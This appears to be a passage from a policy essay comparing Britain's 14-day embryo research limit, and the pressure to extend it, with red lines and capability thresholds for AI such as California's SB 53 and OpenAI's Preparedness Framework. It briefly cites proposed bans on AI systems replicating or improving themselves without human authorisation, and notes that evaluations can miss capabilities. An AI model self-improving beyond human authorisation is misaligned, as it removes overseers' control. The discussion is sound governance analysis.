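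A ceiling of 28 or 30 days would keep some of the advantages of the 14-day limit. Inspectors could still enforce it by counting days, and a committee could not waive it for an exciting experiment. But people who accepted embryo research because the limit was fixed would have learned that it can move, and they might reasonably expect scientists to ask for more time once labs could keep embryos alive for 30 days. This is why Warnock wanted an invariable obstacle.

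Advocates of a 28-day limit argue that scientists would have less reason to ask for another extension, because donated tissue becomes available at about that stage. This is a fairly good argument, but scientists would still have some reason to ask, because donated tissue cannot show an embryo developing from one day to the next. Another argument is that a legislature that lengthens a limit openly, after years of consultation, has not let it erode. This should reassure people who worry about scientists ignoring the rules, but not those who object to what happens to the embryo.

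### What Parliament would have to do

The recommendations of the Nuffield Council and the HFEA have no legal force. To extend the limit to 30 days, Parliament would have to amend the 1990 Act, changing the number of days and removing the primitive streak, which is a separate stopping point. It would also have to decide whether to replace the streak with another landmark, such as the closed neural tube. The HFEA could then license individual projects.

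Some researchers would rather not reopen the question. Lovell-Badge told Science Focus, a British magazine, that he thought most scientists in the field wanted an extension, but the magazine also reported a fear that seeking one could backfire and leave embryo research more restricted. A bill to lengthen the limit would let opponents of embryo research propose their own amendments. Two years after the HFEA made its recommendation, growing a human embryo past 14 days is still a crime in Britain.

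## What the case shows about red lines for AI

Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind, has made more use of the embryo limit in discussing AI than any other writer, and she treats it as a success to copy. She draws lessons from the space race, IVF and the internet in her book *AI Needs You* (Princeton University Press, 2024). She explains in *The Most Transformative Tech of Our Time Needs Your Help* that the politics of these cases interests her more than the engineering. She thinks that scientists and politicians worked with the public in each case to guide a new technology.

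### Harding's use of the Warnock committee

According to a review in the Morning Star, a British socialist newspaper, Harding compares the reproductive technologies of the 1980s with today's large language models in her chapter on embryos. She points out that Warnock produced rules people could agree on during a culture war, and that IVF then stopped being a regular target of political attacks in Britain, though it still is one in the United States.

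This lesson is about how a country reaches a settlement, so it doesn't depend much on the limit being 14 days. If Parliament accepts the Nuffield Council's proposal of 30 days, Britain will still have a regulator, a licensing system and a criminal offence. Few governments have anything similar for AI. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, studied the rules in places that have no leading AI developer of their own. Outside the European Union, they found no binding duty on developers to evaluate their models.

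In *Book Review*, written for Exeter Cathedral, Williams doubts that the example applies to AI. Britain was regulating research within its own borders, whereas AI is a global industry. The British process was also slow, taking eight years from Warnock's appointment to the 1990 Act. Parliament could take that long partly because embryologists could not yet keep embryos alive for anywhere near 14 days, and legislators working on AI may not have that much time.

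### The erosion argument

The same history could support a gloomier lesson, that red lines give way once someone can cross them. Nobody appears to have published this argument about AI using the 2021 change as evidence. Writers on AI who look to biology for precedents tend to choose others. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, examines genetic engineering. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) cites the American framework for research that could be misused to cause mass harm. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an international campaign, cites the United Nations' 2005 declaration on human cloning. A forum post, *Smokey, This is not 'Nam*, complains that people argue about definitions instead of acting when an AI capability arrives, but it is about AI red lines in general.

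Opponents of embryo research have made the argument about embryos. The writer of National Review's *Scientists Kill Embryo Research Time Restrictions* (2021) recalled predicting that scientists would cast the rule aside as soon as they could keep embryos alive for longer. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. People set a limit that nobody can yet reach, so accepting it costs nothing.
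2. Scientists become able to reach it.
3. The benefits of going further become concrete.
4. Those who would gain from going further press for a change.
5. The limit moves.

If AI follows the same pattern, companies will promise to stop at capabilities their models lack, then revise the promise when the models get close to having them.

### How well the history fits

The limit barely restricted scientists at first. Matthews and colleagues point out that supporters of research therefore gave up almost nothing, while people who wanted a total ban gave up their main demand. They think the limit began to look like a compromise on both sides only once the technology had advanced. In comments to the Science Media Centre this month, Smajdor went further and asked whether the limit was ever a moral constraint. She suggested that it may have been only "a pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept".

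This seems right about 1990 but less so about 2016. Both teams of embryologists stopped on or before day 14, though the New York team had no statute to obey. A limit that began as a symbol had become a norm that scientists followed even when, for the first time, they had something to lose by stopping. But for a quarter of a century, nobody could have known whether they would. The World Economic Forum (2025) argues that a useful AI red line should be hard to comply with, and should require much more than a filter on a model's outputs. One advantage of such a line is that regulators would soon learn which companies were willing to comply even when it was hard.

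The timing of the capability fits the argument only roughly, since the calls for a review came when embryologists got near day 14, not past it. *Next Station Stop*, an article from the Charlotte Lozier Institute, an anti-abortion research group, quotes Baylis, who found it ironic that people proposed changing the limit just when it might finally stop someone.

Should a new capability count as a reason for a new limit? The Center for Genetics and Society's *On the 14-Day Rule and Other Limits* compared the rule to a speed limit. Production cars have been able to exceed 110 miles per hour since 1947, and some now exceed 250, but legislators don't raise speed limits to match. The United States did repeal its 55 mph limit, which drivers had widely ignored, but not because of what manufacturers could build. MercatorNet's *Tinkering with embryos up to a limit of 14 days is wrong* instead compares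 the rule to a speed limit "that no car could physically achieve".

MercatorNet's version describes the years before 2016 better, and the Center's explains what should have happened afterwards. If the original reasons for a limit still hold, a faster car doesn't weaken them. The two rules were also lost in different ways. Drivers broke the 55 mph limit until legislators gave up on it, whereas embryologists kept to 14 days while some of them argued for a change. Perfect compliance with an AI red line would therefore not show that the line was secure.

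The claim that the benefits became concrete is weaker. After 2016, scientists could name the experiments they wanted to do, which made their case easier to argue than a general wish to know more. But they could not show that a treatment would follow. Smajdor thinks the benefits are "profoundly speculative". She recalls that scientists once promised cures for all kinds of diseases from embryonic stem cells, and says these promises now look exaggerated.

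Some of those who pressed for change stood to gain from it. Brivanlou ran one of the 2016 experiments and sat on the ISSCR's working group. But interest doesn't fully explain who took which side. Matthews and colleagues list Zernicka-Goetz, whose laboratory ran the other experiment, among those who wanted no change without more rigorous debate, although she later co-wrote the road map to 28 days. Josephine Johnston had called for a review in 2016, but in *ISSCR: grave omission of age limit for embryo research* (2021), she, Baylis and Greely criticised the society for setting no new limit.

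The final step, moving the limit, has happened with the ISSCR's guideline but not with the British statute, so the National Review writer's prediction has only partly come true.

### Other readings of the same events

A rule can change without eroding when people reconsider it in public, hear the objections and decide that a different limit would be better. Matthews and colleagues think the 14-day limit may have lasted so long because of the open deliberation that produced it, and they wanted a comparable process before any change. Britain has roughly followed that advice, but the ISSCR did not, as Baylis complained in her essay for the Royal Society of Canada.

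Smajdor's complaint that the public relied on scientists who stood to gain applies even to the British process. Norah Fogarty was more positive, partly because the Nuffield Council had consulted experts in ethics and regulation as well as science. She also cited a 2025 survey in which only 12% of respondents felt the public was involved in decisions about science and technology. Smajdor and Fogarty can both be right. Consultation gives people a say, but they can use it well only if they can check what experts with a stake in the decision tell them. Checking would be harder with AI, because the companies that want to go further also hold much of the evidence about what their models can do.

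Anyone who wants an AI red line to last should probably put it in legislation, but the embryo case is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The ISSCR changed its guideline five years after the 2016 experiments, while Parliament has left its statute unchanged for ten. However, MercatorNet, which opposes embryo research, lists five safeguards that accompanied the original British settlement and says that later Acts removed three of them. A legislature can still change a statute, though the process is slower and more public and gives opponents a vote to win.

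Inferring a trend from one case is also risky, particularly when people discuss the case because the limit moved. The ISSCR's ban on reproductive cloning attracts less attention because it has not changed. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas makes this point more generally in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). He argues that people underestimate how often restraint succeeds because its failures are memorable, while technologies that nobody built get little attention. He notes that governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also gave up on radiological "death dust".

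Maas doesn't think this makes restraint on AI likely. Countries and companies found it easier to abandon technologies that took a long time to build and earned nothing in the meantime, that belonged to a single institution, or that the public disliked. AI has these features to a lesser degree or not at all.

### Where embryos and AI differ

The embryo limit was unusually easy to check, either by counting days or by looking for the primitive streak, which is visible without disturbing the experiment. No similarly easy check exists for an AI system's ability to help someone build a weapon. Evaluators have to choose tests, and a poor score may mean only that they didn't find the right way to prompt the model.

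Embryo models are a closer parallel to AI than embryos are. *Addressing the ethical issues raised by synthetic human entities with embryo-like features* proposes basing limits on research with them as directly as possible on the features that cause moral concern, rather than on a number of days. AI capability thresholds take the same approach. It limits the features that matter, but someone has to decide whether they are present, which is the kind of dispute Warnock wanted to keep out of court.

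The reasons for the limits differ too. Someone who believes that a 20-day embryo deserves protection will think every experiment that destroys one is wrong, whatever precautions the laboratory takes. Most AI red lines exist to prevent harm to other people. A company might therefore argue that better safeguards have made a once unacceptable capability tolerable, and it could be right, in which case moving the line would be consistent with the line's purpose. But a mistake could harm millions of people who had no part in the decision.

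Commercial pressure is much stronger in AI than in embryo research. Embryology laboratories don't sell 15-day embryos, and one that waits five years for permission loses publications and perhaps some grants. An AI company that waits may lose customers and investors. One start-up founder interviewed for a study of AI researchers said that leading AI laboratories need to raise another $20 billion every year. Embryologists also have to publish to get credit for their work, so other people find out when they reach a limit. An AI company can profit from a model without ever releasing it.

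Relaxing the embryo limit would be fairly easy to reverse. Parliament could raise it to 30 days and return it to 14 if it disliked the results, and the laboratories would have no embryos left over. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, nobody can recall all the copies. Vermeer finds that physical assets are far easier to govern than non-physical ones, which suggests that controls would work better on the computer chips used to train AI than on the finished model.

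Most of these differences make an AI red line harder to hold than the 14-day rule. However, the scale of the possible harm from AI may help, because it gives governments a reason to cooperate that they never had with embryos. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* argues that even rival states share an interest in avoiding disasters that would cross their borders.

### The embryo limit beside two AI thresholds

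California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, places duties on developers of "frontier" models, defined as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. OpenAI's own policy for dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, includes a "critical" level for cyberattacks, at which OpenAI says it will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

| | British embryo limit | California's compute threshold | OpenAI's critical cyber threshold |
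|---|---|---|---|
| What happens at the line | Going further is a crime | Legal duties on catastrophic risk and safety incidents | Development halts until OpenAI specifies safeguards |
| Within reach at the start? | No | Yes, or very nearly, for the largest developers | No |
| Who can change it | Parliament | California's legislature | OpenAI |
| Measure | Days, or the primitive streak | Operations used in training | OpenAI's tests and judgement |
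| Has it moved? | No | Still 10^26 in mid-2026, according to Schwab and colleagues | OpenAI revised the framework in 2025; the *Global Call* still quoted the halt rule in 2026 |

Only the embryo limit is a red line in the strict sense. A developer may cross California's threshold as long as it meets the duties that apply above it. OpenAI's rule is closer to a prohibition, but it ends once the company has written a standard for its own safeguards.

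OpenAI's threshold best fits the start of the erosion argument, because the company set it above what its models could do and can change it without anyone else's approval. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to check first that the adjustment would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and to announce any change it made. The ISSCR never had such a clause, and embryologists had less need of one.

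The compute threshold is nearly as easy to count as days, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If the threshold stays at 10^26 operations, increasingly dangerous models will fall below it, so legislators might have to lower it to preserve its effect. Counting days worked for embryos because a 14-day embryo in 2026 is at the same stage as one in 1990.

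Companies do sometimes keep to a limit when it costs them something. The *Global Call* gives the example of Anthropic, which had a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. Early in 2026, the company refused to drop its terms against using its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. But those terms limited what a customer could do with existing models, not how capable the company would let its next model become.

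### What campaigners and AI researchers want

The *Global Call* began in September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly. It asks governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and over 90 organisations have signed it. The signatories include 15 winners of Nobel Prizes or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign.

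The campaign defines red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. It doesn't endorse a particular list, but its examples include letting AI launch nuclear weapons and developing systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation. The nuclear example resembles the 14-day rule in 1990, because the United States and China have already agreed that humans should keep control of these weapons, and neither gives up much by agreeing. A ban on unauthorised self-improvement would restrict developers more, because many of them want AI to do AI research.

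The organisers held six workshops in five countries within six months and report that the same six areas of risk came up at each, from weapons of mass destruction to children's safety. This is still far from agreement on where to draw the line in each area. By early December 2026 governments appear to have reached no such agreement, though under the campaign's plan for the year, a declaration opening treaty negotiations would have counted as progress.

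In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the study that recorded the founder's remark about investors, Field, Douglas and Krueger asked researchers about red lines for AI that does AI research. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits. The interviewers defined a red line loosely, as a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if someone crosses it.

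Twenty of the 25 ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were split on whether red lines would help, and even supporters saw problems. A precise threshold, such as a score on a particular test, gradually stops matching the danger it should capture, while a vague one is hard to apply. One company researcher expected verification to be "a nightmare". They also worried that a line could be set so early that it blocked useful work, or too late to be of any use. A former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Warnock saw much the same appeal in a fixed number of days.

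Almost all the participants supported measures to make AI development more transparent, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research. Five clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, often before the interviewer had raised it. One company researcher predicted that any threshold chosen now would look "pretty silly" later, because models might pass it without much happening. This argument is similar to the one scientists made against the 14-day rule, and it might be correct. But transparency alone postpones the decision about whether to stop until the capability has arrived, when companies will have the most to gain from continuing.

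The sample was small and not random, and fewer than one in seven of those invited took part, so the split is weak evidence of what AI researchers as a whole think. Many participants also worked for companies that a red line would restrain. Smajdor's point about embryologists applies to them too, because they know the subject better than almost anyone and some of them would gain if the line were never drawn. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep advanced coding or research AI for their own use. If they are right, outsiders may not learn that a company has crossed a red line until well afterwards.
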